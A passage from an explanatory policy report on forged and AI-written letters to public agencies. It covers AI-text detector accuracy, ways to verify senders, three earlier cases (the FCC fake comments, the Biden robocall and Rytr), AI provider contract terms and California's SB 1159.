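| Human blog posts of about 200 words, flagged as AI | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | Jabarian and Imas |
| AI blog posts of about 200 words, missed | 0–1% | 0–4.5% | 0–2.1% | Jabarian and Imas |
| Human texts under 50 words, flagged as AI | 0–2.5% | 0–3.3% | Rejected some texts | Jabarian and Imas |
| AI texts from a simple prompt, missed | 0% | 1% | Under 1% | Epoch AI |
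| AI texts imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% | Epoch AI |
| Human summaries from 2013–15 with light AI editing, flagged as AI | 64% | 38% | No result | *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* |

The blog posts are closest in length to a car-wash letter. The detectors' error rates on them are slightly too low, because Jabarian and Imas gave each detector the cut-off that worked best on the same texts used to test it. Epoch AI's imitation test, which gave the model five samples of an author's writing, may be closer to what a determined vendor would do. A vendor that stores supporters' old messages, as Quorum does, may have such samples.

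A vendor could also buy a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught most passages after one such program rewrote them, while GPTZero missed about half or more. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that fewer than 4 percent of AI rewrites remained detectable. The two studies used different texts, so their results may not conflict, but an agency can't count on catching a vendor that uses a humanizer.

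Letters that a person wrote and an AI edited are even harder to classify, partly because people disagree about what should count as AI writing. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only if the AI has changed enough of it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) counts any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even in a test set where the lightest edits typically changed 2 percent of the words. If a resident asked ChatGPT to fix the spelling in her letter, the paper would count the letter as AI prose, but Pangram probably wouldn't label it AI-assisted.

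Some detectors return a "mixed" verdict in such cases. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. False alarms were rare when only an "AI" verdict counted, but about ten times as common for GPTZero when mixed and less confident verdicts counted too. An agency that wants to catch edited letters would have to accept more false accusations.

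Professional human editing can also affect the score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after such editing and found that some detectors became more likely to classify them as AI and others less likely. A letter carefully edited by a trade association's staff could therefore trigger one detector but not another.

AI detectors have been unfair to some groups. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. The rate fell to 11.6 percent after the researchers had an AI revise the essays. Schnell cautions that current detectors may behave differently, but a water district with many immigrant residents should still test a detector on their letters before relying on it.

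Cost isn't a serious obstacle to screening letters. At the prices Jabarian and Imas found, screening 10,000 letters with Pangram would cost between $16 and $227, depending on how the company charged for length.

### Why a perfect detector answers the wrong question

Schnell points out that classifying a text as human- or machine-written is a different task from establishing that a particular person wrote it. The district couldn't use even a perfect detector to determine which letters to count.

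| Letter | Perfect detector's verdict | Did the named person authorise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Resident writes her own letter | Human | Yes |
| Resident has ChatGPT write a letter from her notes, then sends it | AI | Yes |
| Edited letter from the campaign | Mixed | Yes |
| Tick-box letter | AI | Yes, within the limits of what the box covered |
| Name-list letter drafted by a model | AI | No |
| Name-list letter drafted by the association's staff | Human | No |

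Suppose 2,000 residents write to the board independently, and AI wrote 18 percent of their letters, the share Liang and colleagues estimated for complaint text. If the district discards every AI-written letter, it ignores about 360 real people. A dishonest association could avoid the filter by paying someone to write 20 versions of the letter without AI and printing a different name on each copy.

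The California committee's proposed amendments to SB 1159 draw a similar distinction. They would protect people's right to use AI in their own dealings with an agency, at an ordinary volume, and prohibit using it to pretend that a person had taken part. The committee noted that AI can be especially valuable to people with disabilities. A blanket filter would exclude some of the residents who find it hardest to write to the board.

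Detectors can still help an agency test a campaign's claims. If the association told the board that every resident had written their letter unaided, and a good detector classified 9,000 of the 10,000 letters as AI-written, the board would have a reason to ask for the consent records. To find out whether anyone had forged a letter, it would still need to check those records or contact the residents.

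### Checking who sent the letter

The most direct check is to ask each sender to confirm the comment. Weiss calls this "outside verification": the agency's website sends a code to the commenter's email address or phone and accepts the comment only after the person enters it. If a forger has given a resident's real email address, the resident receives the code and learns that someone is using her name. If the message includes the full text of the letter, the check also works for tick-box letters, because the supporter can read the sentence about the van before the board does.

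A forger can get around this by setting up thousands of email addresses, though that takes some work and leaves a trail for investigators. If an agency takes comments by ordinary email, an automatic reply may not reach the resident. Several of the Southern California emails came from one CiviClick address, so a reply could have gone to the vendor instead. The agency needs each resident's own contact details, which a campaign may leave out.

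Confirmation emails are easy to automate, but requiring a reply will lose some genuine comments because people miss emails, mistake them for spam or don't have an address they check. Supporters recruited with a single click may be particularly unlikely to click again a day later. Whether they confirm may be a fair measure of how much they care, but the requirement would also hurt honest campaigns by groups whose members are busy or rarely online.

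A secure portal, which the Southern California air district is considering, can require an account with a password and a code. Weiss thought this would be very effective against bots but impractical for people who comment once in their lives. The district would also have to run the portal and help people who were locked out. A simpler portal might use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs in 2019 as a quick way to slow bots down, but acknowledged that programs learn to solve them and that some people with disabilities can't. AI agents can now fill in web forms, so a CAPTCHA is probably weaker protection than it was then. It also doesn't stop a worker from typing in stolen names by hand.

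Milder checks are less likely to deter people. Nader Afzalan, a planning researcher interviewed by Planning Magazine, suggests asking for a ZIP code or a fact about the person's connection to the issue, such as whether they cycle regularly. These questions would catch careless campaigns and letters from outside the area. But a vendor with a customer list already has the ZIP codes, and a model that can invent personal details for a letter can also invent a connection to the issue.

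Contacting a sample of the people named on letters can reveal forgery after the letters arrive, without any extra work for most commenters. But the method depends on people replying. When the air district emailed 172 people, about 3 percent replied. At that rate, an agency would have to contact some 3,400 people to hear from 100, and those 100 might not be typical.

A better approach is to choose a few people at random and try hard to reach them all. Suppose the water district picks 60 names, phones and visits them, and reaches 45, of whom nine deny sending a letter. Depending on what the other 15 would have said, between 15 and 40 percent of the 60 would disown their letters, which is precise enough for the board to act on. At half an hour per person, this would take 30 staff hours, which a small district could probably manage for one important vote but not for every agenda item.

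If the letters include home addresses, the agency can also mail postcards to the supposed senders. Postage for a random sample of 500 would cost a few hundred dollars. Residents could report that they never wrote, and the post office might return cards sent to people who don't exist.

People can feel investigated when an agency follows up on their letters. The First Amendment Coalition, which opposes SB 1159, told the California committee that agencies trying to identify AI use might have to interrogate members of the public, and that this could discourage people from taking part. Staff can reduce that risk by sampling letters from both sides, explaining that the letters were chosen at random, and asking only whether the person sent or authorised the letter.

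Agencies can also look for duplicate senders and repeated text. This was easy with the 2017 net neutrality comments, because only 6 percent were unique. Some of the people behind them used software to swap in synonyms, but the template was still visible. Weiss shows that a sentence with eight parts and three options for each can produce 6,561 versions, all with the same structure. A language model can vary the structure too, which makes comparing texts much less useful.

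Internet addresses are still informative, as the New Mexico investigation showed, but only if the agency collects comments through its own website rather than from a vendor's servers. People in the same library, office or nursing home can also share an address. Weiss advises against blocking addresses that send many comments, which would penalise people who comment from the same place, or foreign addresses, which would exclude Americans serving overseas. An agency can more safely use a cluster of comments from one address to decide which names to sample.

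Some people have good reasons not to identify themselves. Oakland Privacy, another opponent of SB 1159, points out that California's open meetings law lets people comment to local boards under an alias. A tenant might fear her landlord, or an employee of a car wash might support the water rule. An agency could accept anonymous comments but report them separately from those of confirmed residents. It could also confirm people's identities but keep their names private. Afzalan suggests this might encourage franker answers, though people would have to trust the agency to protect their data.

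The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill that went before a committee in July, aims to help federal agencies manage mass and computer-generated comments, but describes mass comments as "a vital part of the regulatory process". An agency that made every supporter of an organised campaign prove their identity, while accepting a company's letter without question, would treat those supporters as less trustworthy than the company.

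### Reporting a campaign to a model provider

Once several residents have disowned their letters, the district could report the campaign to the company whose model wrote them, but it usually won't know which company that is. A commercial detector estimates whether a text is AI-generated and can't identify the account that produced it. A watermark match could point to the provider that uses that pattern. But the provider may keep its checking tool private, because forgers could use a public one to test their letters until they passed.

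The vendor is easier to identify. Its name may appear in the sending address, in the email's routing data or in a link at the bottom. The district could ask the vendor and the association which model they used. If neither answers, it could send the same report to all the large providers and cloud companies. Each company could then search its customer list for the vendor's name, which would work even if residents had edited the letters or the company had already deleted the text.

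A useful report would include the vendor's name, the dates, the exact wording of several disowned letters and what the residents said about them. The district could remove the residents' names and addresses, since the provider can search for the wording without them. It should send the report quickly, because providers often delete prompts within 30 days. It should also say that it hasn't established that AI was involved. A provider that finds no match can't conclude that the letters are genuine, and if it does find a match, its privacy promises to customers may limit what it can tell the district.

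The district could avoid most of this investigation by asking organisers who submit letters in bulk to identify themselves. On a short form, they could state who paid for the campaign, which vendor ran it, how residents gave their consent, and whether AI drafted the letters and, if so, which provider supplied the model. Dishonest organisers might lie, which would give the district a specific false statement to investigate, or send their letters one at a time, which would leave an unexplained surge in letters to sample.

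## Who was held responsible in three earlier cases

No court or regulator appears to have decided who is responsible when an AI model writes to an official in the name of someone who never agreed. Three earlier US cases raised similar questions about millions of fake comments to a federal agency, a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice, and an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. The outcomes depended mostly on what each party knew about the deception. The main exception was a phone carrier, which agreed to pay $1 million because it had vouched for a caller's number without checking it.

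### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet companies to treat all content equally. New York Attorney General Letitia James concluded in a 2021 report that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments* describes the two main sources. A 19-year-old college student in California submitted 9.3 million comments supporting net neutrality rules, all under invented names. A campaign by Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members included AT&T, Comcast and Charter, produced another 8.5 million comments supporting repeal. Many of these used the names and addresses of real people, some of whom were dead. The student's comments correspond to the invented-person letters in the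 car-wash example, and those sent by the industry's contractors correspond to the name-list letters.

Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on the campaign. The group hoped the comments would give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, according to Law & Crime, which quotes James's report at length. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the campaign used six lead generators, businesses that collect and sell people's contact details.

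Most of the comments were meant to come from co-registration. People would give their details in return for a reward, such as a discounted children's movie or a free trial of a male enhancement product, and would see an invitation to join the campaign next to the offer. If the firms had done this honestly, the comments would have been similar to the tick-box letter, with consent from people who were mainly interested in the reward. Instead, nearly all of the firms made up the responses.

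James found that Fluent, the largest of the firms, "never asked a single person" for consent. It was responsible for about 4.8 million of the fake comments and 360,000 of the more than half a million fake letters sent to members of Congress as part of the same industry effort. Another firm claimed that its advertisements had persuaded 1.5 million people to comment, but it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from a stolen database posted online and most of the rest from its own work on an earlier FCC proceeding. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* identifies this firm as LCX Digital.

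Several layers of contracting separated the funder from the forgery. Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired LCX. An intermediary could also know more than its client. Ifficient, a Denver marketing company, knew that two of its suppliers had provided names without people's consent, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado marketing company to pay state after violating consumer privacy rights* (2023). It still told its client that everyone had expressly agreed.

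The six firms settled with New York, three in 2021 and three in 2023. Insurance Journal (2023) gives the total for the second group.

| Firm | Fake comments | New York settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | About 4.8 million | $3.7 million |
| Opt-Intelligence | 250,000 | $550,000 |
| React2Media | 329,000 | $150,000 |
| LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient | Millions between them | $615,000 in total |

These payments add up to about $5 million, slightly more than the industry group had spent on the campaign. Fluent paid about 77 cents per fake comment and Opt-Intelligence $2.20, perhaps because Opt-Intelligence had also passed work to other firms that forged comments. The settlements required the first three firms, which had worked on more than 100 other campaigns, to reform how they run future ones. Colorado separately collected $21,250 from Ifficient for selling the details of about 850,000 residents,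 or 2.5 cents per person. It also required the company to prove every year for five years that it was obeying state law.

James did not penalise Broadband for America, the companies that funded it or their lobbying firm. She wrote that her office had found no evidence that the companies or the lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, and so had not found that they broke New York law. The lead generators had faked the consent or passed on names they knew were bad. The industry group had bought what its suppliers described as real support, so it was partly a victim of the deception.

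That explanation is less convincing because the group received warnings. In early May 2017, shortly after the group began submitting comments, people told reporters that comments had appeared in their names without their consent. Common Dreams (2021) quotes James's finding that the group and its lobbying firm knew of these accounts, and discussed and linked to them in emails. The warnings continued for months. James also criticised the organisers for hiding the industry's involvement and for "paying dubious vendors for volume rather than quality" (New Statesman, 2021).

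The group could have known about the complaints without knowing that a supplier was inventing its records. It might have assumed that a few people had forgotten what they clicked on, as Williams did when North Carolina residents disowned their emails. But the complaints were a good reason to ask the lead generators for proof, and a serious check of Fluent's records would probably have exposed the fraud. Holding clients liable only for what they directly know gives them a reason not to ask for that proof.

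James judged the evidence as a prosecutor, and no court tested her conclusion. Another prosecutor, using a different law, might decide that ignoring months of complaints was enough. James seems to have thought the existing rules were too weak. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* lists her recommendations, which include stronger laws against unauthorised comments and more accountability for advocacy groups and their vendors.

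In the same inquiry, investigators approached CQ Roll Call, a company much more like today's advocacy vendors. It ran a newsroom in Washington and helped lobbyists build digital "grassroots" campaigns. An earlier Gizmodo article used FCC logs to explain why a set of matching comments had led investigators to the company. That they approached it doesn't show wrongdoing, and CQ Roll Call is not among the six firms that settled.

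### The robocall in President Biden's voice

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote" for November. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) uses the emails, texts and payments of the people involved to reconstruct how the call was made.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and emailed it to a street magician he knew who was familiar with AI. The magician produced the recording that day with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and Kramer's father sent him $150. Kramer then gave the recording and a list of voters to Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays clients' messages over the phone. It placed 9,581 calls using Life Corporation's equipment; the two companies were under the same ownership. Lingo Telecom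 was the first carrier to handle some of the calls.

Kramer also chose the number that would appear on voters' phones. It belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run Biden's write-in campaign. Confused voters began calling her that evening.

Kramer plainly knew the whole plan. He told investigators that he had picked the number deliberately. A day earlier, he had said publicly that neither the calling company nor the magician had known what he was doing. But in the email with the script, he told the magician "We are launching around 6pm on Sunday", so the magician had reason to think that somebody would hear the result. Voice Broadcasting had the recording, and with Kramer's permission it added a sentence telling people to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. These facts don't prove that the magician or the company understood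 the plan, but both had more information than a provider that receives a request for a letter about car washes.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID on his calls. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Federal law prohibits causing a phone service to transmit misleading caller information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The fake voice helped the FCC prove that intent but wasn't itself the violation, so the FCC would have needed a different law if Kramer had used his own number.

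The FCC's case against Lingo concerned the rating Lingo gave Kramer's calls, not what it knew about the recording. US carriers rate calls by how sure they are that the caller has a right to use the number. Lingo gave Kramer's calls the highest rating "without making any effort to verify" the information, the FCC said when it proposed a $2 million fine. Lingo settled for $1 million. It also agreed to confirm each customer's identity and line of business with independent records, according to Mintz (2024), a law firm. The company told Fortune (2024) that it had no part in producing the calls and had followed the rules. The first claim appears to be true, but the FCC's case didn't depend on it.

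New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression, a felony, and for impersonating a candidate. He faced 11 counts of each at trial in June 2025 and told jurors he had meant the calls as a warning about the dangers of AI, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). The jury acquitted him on every count. Juries don't publish reasons, so the verdict doesn't show whether the jurors believed him, doubted that the calls suppressed votes, or thought the impersonation law didn't apply.

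Kramer then lost a civil suit over the same calls. The League of Women Voters and three voters had sued him along with Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo. Kramer never responded, so the court treated the factual claims against him as true. A magistrate judge found him liable on all four counts in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). The counts involved the Voting Rights Act, two state laws on political calls and a federal law on automated calls. A district judge approved the recommendation that November. The acquittal didn't prevent this because the civil claims relied on different laws and a lower standard of proof.

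Each of the three voters won $7,500. The federal law on automated calls provides $500 and the state laws $2,000, and the court tripled the total because Kramer had acted knowingly. He was liable even though he didn't place the calls himself, because the companies that did were acting as his agents. The decision carries less weight as a precedent because nobody argued Kramer's side in court.

In December 2025, Kramer, who designed the scheme, was still refusing to pay either the voters or the FCC. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he told the Associated Press in an email about the civil case, as Insurance Journal (2025) reports. The carrier agreed to pay $1 million, though it may have known least about the scheme.

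The two calling companies fought the civil suit at first, arguing that they had not "initiated" the calls. A judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground in March 2025, according to TCPAWorld (2025). The judge found the claim against them plausible but did not decide whether they were liable. Life Corporation (2024) had also told the court that having to review every message sent with its equipment would be "sweeping, unworkable, and unjustified".

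A year later both companies agreed to do roughly that. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) requires an employee to listen to the recording for each calling campaign before any calls go out. Clients must sign a statement for every number they want to display, and software must check that the number matches the client. If the reviewer finds a faked number or an intimidating message, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse the client's business in future and tell the authorities. The judgment requires no payment to the voters.

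ElevenLabs and the magician were not defendants in the civil suit, and the FCC's order against Kramer imposed nothing on either. The magician came forward publicly a month after the calls and later gave a statement in the civil case. Pindrop, an audio security company, analysed the recording and identified ElevenLabs' software as the source. Bloomberg reported within a week of the calls that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible. The suspension came after the story was in the news and too late to affect the calls. OpenAI's suspension of Delphi that same month also followed news coverage.

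The laws that the FCC and the voters relied on help explain why ElevenLabs wasn't held responsible. It hadn't placed a call, displayed a false number or sent a political message. A claim against it would have needed a legal theory that covers supplying a tool someone else misuses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried such a theory against Rytr later that year.

### Rytr and the means to deceive

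Rytr sells an AI writing service that included an option for generating customer reviews and testimonials. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of violating the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC alleged that the option's "likely only use" was to create fake ones. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC issued a final order barring it for 20 years from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

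The FTC didn't allege that Rytr had posted a fake review. It relied on a theory called "means and instrumentalities", under which a company that puts the means of deceiving the public into other people's hands breaks the law itself. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which later cancelled the settlement, lists three situations in which courts or the agency have accepted the theory:

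- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it on their customers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

The FTC also called the service unfair. A practice is unfair under the law if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

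Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented in 2024. Ferguson argued that the tool had honest uses, such as giving a real customer a first draft to edit, and that Rytr wasn't accused of knowing about any deception. Under the FTC's theory, he wrote, makers of pencils, printers or word processors could be liable for a false advertisement. Holyoak objected that the agency had no evidence that anyone had posted a fake review written with Rytr, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*.

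The pencil comparison is not very good because a pencil doesn't compose the review. The FTC had complained that Rytr's tool composed reviews without regard for accuracy. If a customer typed a few words and the tool supplied a detailed account of using the product, the false details came from the tool, much as they would come from a model that invented the van on Mill Road. A pencil maker also can't see that one buyer has written tens of thousands of reviews. It is hard to think of many honest reasons to produce that many, so the volume might have given Rytr reason to know that something was wrong.

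Holyoak's objection is harder to answer because the FTC had shown what subscribers generated but not whether they posted it, and an unposted draft deceives nobody. The agency could have looked for the reviews online. It could also have sought a narrower remedy, such as a limit on how many reviews one account could generate, which would still have let an honest customer get a first draft.

The FTC announced on December 22, 2025, that it had set the order aside, according to CFO Dive. That July, the White House had told the agency in the AI Action Plan to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Ferguson was the FTC's chairman by then, and the new order lists only him and one other commissioner, Mark Meador.

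Their reasoning largely follows the two dissents. They found that the 2024 complaint fitted none of the three situations. Rytr hadn't written deceptive marketing material itself, and its service had honest uses. The complaint also never alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that customers were using the reviews to deceive people, or even that anyone had published them. They also rejected the unfairness claim because the complaint didn't show a likely injury or weigh it against the benefits. They concluded that, without a violation, the ban protected nobody and burdened innovation.

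Rytr agreed to the cancellation, so nobody argued against it, and no court ruled on either version. The facts were the same in both years, but the commission's membership and the administration's AI policy had changed, so a future commission could revive the broader theory. The 2025 order rejects the idea that a tool is illegal because somebody might misuse it, but it still leaves suppliers liable if they have reason to know what their customers are doing.

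### The same roles in an advocacy campaign

The table matches each role in the car-wash campaign with the nearest party in the three cases. The last row covers a company that only carries messages, such as an email service the vendor might use.

| Role | Net neutrality comments | Biden robocall | Rytr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Broadband for America: no penalty | Kramer: $6 million fine and $22,500 in damages, acquitted of crimes | Subscribers: not part of the case |
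| Vendor | Six lead generators: about $5 million in New York settlements | Voice Broadcasting and Life: agreed to check future calls | Rytr: 20-year ban, cancelled after a year |
| Provider | None | ElevenLabs: no penalty | Not part of the case |
| Message carrier | None | Lingo: $1 million and customer checks | None |

The trade association could end up like either Kramer or Broadband for America. If it gave the vendor a list of car-wash customers and told it to sign their names, its emails would probably show that, as Kramer's did. If it paid $2.50 for each new supporter and accepted the vendor's word that they had all agreed, it would be more like Broadband for America. Residents might then complain during the campaign. In New York in 2021, a client that ignored such complaints avoided a penalty, but the association would be unwise to expect the same treatment elsewhere.

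A vendor that recruits supporters itself is in much the same business as the lead generators. This is the closest match in the table. It doesn't depend on AI, because Fluent needed only a list of names and would have been just as responsible if a model had written a new comment for each name.

A vendor that only supplies software is closer to Voice Broadcasting. CiviClick's description of itself as a "conduit" resembles the argument that the calling companies hadn't initiated the calls. But that argument was about what it means to "initiate" a call under a telephone law, and a court would have to interpret different wording in a case about emails.

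The remedy also applies only partly to the car-wash letters, because an employee can hear from one recording that it imitates the president but can't tell from reading 50 letters whether the residents agreed to them. The useful part of the calling companies' settlement is the signed statement for each number. The equivalent for letters would be a consent record for each resident.

Of the parties in these cases, the model provider most resembles ElevenLabs. It would usually have a better excuse, because a request for a car-wash letter doesn't reveal an impersonation. It would also be harder to trace than ElevenLabs, whose software Pindrop identified from the recording alone.

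A provider isn't much like Lingo either, although both are large companies that handle other people's messages without choosing them. Lingo paid because the FCC's rules made it responsible for the rating it gave each call, and it gave the best rating to a caller it hadn't checked. A model provider doesn't currently certify to anyone that a resident has consented. That could change if providers began verifying advocacy vendors and let them advertise it. A provider that approved a vendor without looking at its records would deserve the same criticism as Lingo, even though the FCC's rules wouldn't apply.

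The Rytr case is of limited use for letters because the FTC's law concerns deception in commerce, such as fake reviews that mislead buyers, and a false letter misleads a water board that is deciding on a rule. Still, the third situation on the FTC's list is a sensible guide to when a supplier becomes responsible. A provider that has only seen polite requests for letters has no particular reason to know that a vendor is forging them. But if the water district sends the provider the vendor's name and a dozen letters that residents have disowned, and the provider keeps serving the vendor without asking questions, it will find it much harder to plead ignorance about the next campaign.

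## How contracts and statutes divide responsibility

A resident who discovered a forged letter could try to sue the company whose model wrote it. If she won, the provider could probably make the vendor cover the cost, because OpenAI and Anthropic both include this in their contracts with business customers. The contracts are fairly clear about what providers and vendors owe each other, but it is much less clear what any of the companies owes the resident or the water board. California's main new law on the subject, SB 1159, doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027.

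### What a vendor promises

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow a vendor to build Claude into a product for its own customers, but make the vendor responsible for all activity under its account. In the car-wash campaign, that includes what the association's staff and the residents do with the software. All of them must follow Anthropic's usage policy, so the vendor needs its own terms requiring them to do so. The vendor must also warn them not to rely on factual claims in the model's output without checking them. A resident who reads that warning has reason to check her letter for an invented van, but the contract doesn't require the vendor to show her the letter.

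The vendor also promises that it has "all rights and permissions required to submit Inputs", meaning whatever it sends to the model. That promise is probably false if the vendor sends Claude names from a stolen list. But it doesn't cover what the vendor does with the letter afterwards, so a vendor could avoid breaking it by asking for a letter without a name and adding the signature later.

Another term, which would be more useful to an investigator, requires customers to "cooperate with reasonable requests for information" that help Anthropic enforce its usage policy, including requests to verify how they use its services. The policy doesn't require consent records, but Anthropic could apparently already ask an advocacy vendor for a sample of them. A vendor that refused a reasonable request would be breaking its contract.

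OpenAI imposed similar duties in the May 2025 edition of its Services Agreement. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, a revised agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, so some details may have changed. The 2025 edition made vendors "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and prohibited them from letting users violate the law, OpenAI's policies or other people's rights. It also required vendors to get certain consents from their users, but only so that OpenAI could deliver the service and account administrators could do their work. A vendor could get all of those consents without asking a resident whether she wanted to write to the water board.

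The contract between the vendor and the client should include a promise that supporters agreed to their letters. The vendor will want this promise from a client that uploads a list of customers, and the client will want it from a vendor that recruits residents. Ifficient gave its client such an assurance during the net neutrality campaign, and it was false. These promises help decide who pays after a dispute, but they are poor evidence that anyone consented.

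### Who pays for a claim

Both providers' contracts contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's costs if an outsider sues it. The contracts also cap most of what the provider and vendor can owe each other.

| Term | Anthropic, current | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider covers the vendor for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Vendor covers the provider for | Claims about its inputs, or about use that breaks the usage policy | Claims about its application or content, or about use that breaks the agreement |
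| Exception if the provider did wrong | Yes | None in the indemnity clause |
| Cap on most other liability | Fees from the past 12 months | Fees from the past 12 months |
| Grounds for suspension | Reasonable belief that the vendor or a user is breaking the rules | The vendor breaks the agreement or OpenAI's policies |
| How the provider can end the contract | 30 days' notice, for any reason | Serious breach that the vendor doesn't fix within 30 days of notice |

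The providers' indemnities would rarely help a vendor accused of forging letters. In its November 2026 service terms, OpenAI still promises to cover intellectual property claims over API output, but a resident whose name appears on a false letter would not normally bring that kind of claim.

The vendor's indemnity is much broader, and the cap doesn't apply to it. Suppose a resident wins $10,000 from Anthropic over a name-list letter. The vendor broke the usage policy, so it would normally owe Anthropic the $10,000 plus the cost of the defence. If Anthropic breached its contract with the vendor, it would owe at most the vendor's fees for the past year, which come to $41 if the car-wash campaign was the vendor's only business. Anthropic wouldn't have to pay for lost profits, and it accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension.

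The vendor's indemnity protects Anthropic only to the extent that the vendor can pay, and it does not cover Anthropic's own violations of law. If a court found that Anthropic had broken the law by continuing to serve a vendor after repeated warnings, the vendor could refuse to cover that part of the claim. The vendor also controls the defence, so the company accused of forgery could choose Anthropic's lawyers, though Anthropic can reject a settlement that would make it admit wrongdoing.

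Providers will usually prefer suspension to termination, because 30 days is long enough for the water board to vote. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI could also ask a vendor to suspend the account of a single user who broke the rules, and suspend it itself if the vendor was slow. If the car-wash association had its own account, OpenAI could therefore suspend it without cutting off the vendor's other clients.

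The contracts also affect what the water district can find out. Anthropic treats a vendor's prompts and outputs as the vendor's confidential information. It may disclose them when a law or court order requires it, so the district might need a subpoena, and Anthropic must normally tell the vendor. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was more flexible after OpenAI had suspended a vendor, allowing it to share information about abusive content where reasonably necessary to protect someone else from harm.

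A resident whose name came from a list is not a party to any of these contracts, and neither is the water board. California sometimes lets an outsider enforce a contract, but its Supreme Court held in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019) that benefiting the outsider must have been a motivating purpose of the contract. Anthropic's ban on impersonation protects people like her, but a judge would probably conclude that the contract's main purpose was to sell access to Claude, so she would need to rely on some other law.

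### What SB 1159 changes

CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026) transcribes the hearing on SB 1159, where the bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, described a city of fewer than 10,000 people receiving 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a meeting. Its staff would have to find the three or four that came from real residents. Both houses approved the final version of the bill with no votes against it, and the governor signed it on September 30, 2026.

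The law excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from the definition of "person", "member of the public" and similar terms in seven California laws. These cover public records, open meetings, state rulemaking, environmental review and coastal planning. One of them, the Brown Act, requires local bodies such as water boards to let members of the public speak on agenda items, but they won't have to let an AI agent speak.

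The change doesn't affect the Political Reform Act, the state's lobbying law. The first version of the bill also covered that act, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, but the final version leaves it out.

SB 1159 does not list which letters an agency may disregard. The new definitions imply that the board has no obligations regarding a letter from an invented person, or a name-list letter that no resident was involved in. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that no agency currently treats AI as a person, so it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". The car-wash letters all carry a person's name, so the board would first have to establish which names were false.

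Under the committee's proposal, people could still use AI for their own dealings with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". One edited letter per resident easily meets that test. The tick-box letter is less certain, but ticking a box might be enough, since Cabaldon told the hearing that the bill wouldn't diminish mass campaigns but that human beings had to be involved "at some point in that chain of command".

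These cases are hard to separate, even in the legislature's own example. SB 1159 cites British AI platforms that generate objections to planning applications as proof of the threat. The Assembly committee says one of them, Objector, drafts objections for people upset about a particular application. That sounds like the personal use the law permits.

Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, objected that officials would decide which comments were human "without any clear criteria". The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could simply declare someone to be an AI and leave their comment out of the record. Both groups also argued that agencies could already narrow or refuse excessive records requests. That power doesn't help a board reviewing comments work out whether 10,000 residents really oppose a rule.

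The lack of criteria is a more serious problem. Senator Suzette Martinez Valladares asked Cabaldon whether a local government could violate people's First Amendment rights by mistakenly ignoring a human comment. He agreed that this was a central question and asked, "if you get it right 99% of the time, what happens to the 1%?" If the water board received 10,000 genuine letters, a 1% error rate would mean ignoring 100 residents. Cabaldon hoped to add a standard or a safe harbor for agencies, but the final law has neither, and it gives ignored residents no way to appeal. It lets agencies use AI developers' detection tools, but those tools don't have to work on text. A cautious board will probably keep counting a letter until the named resident denies sending it.

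### A prohibition without a penalty

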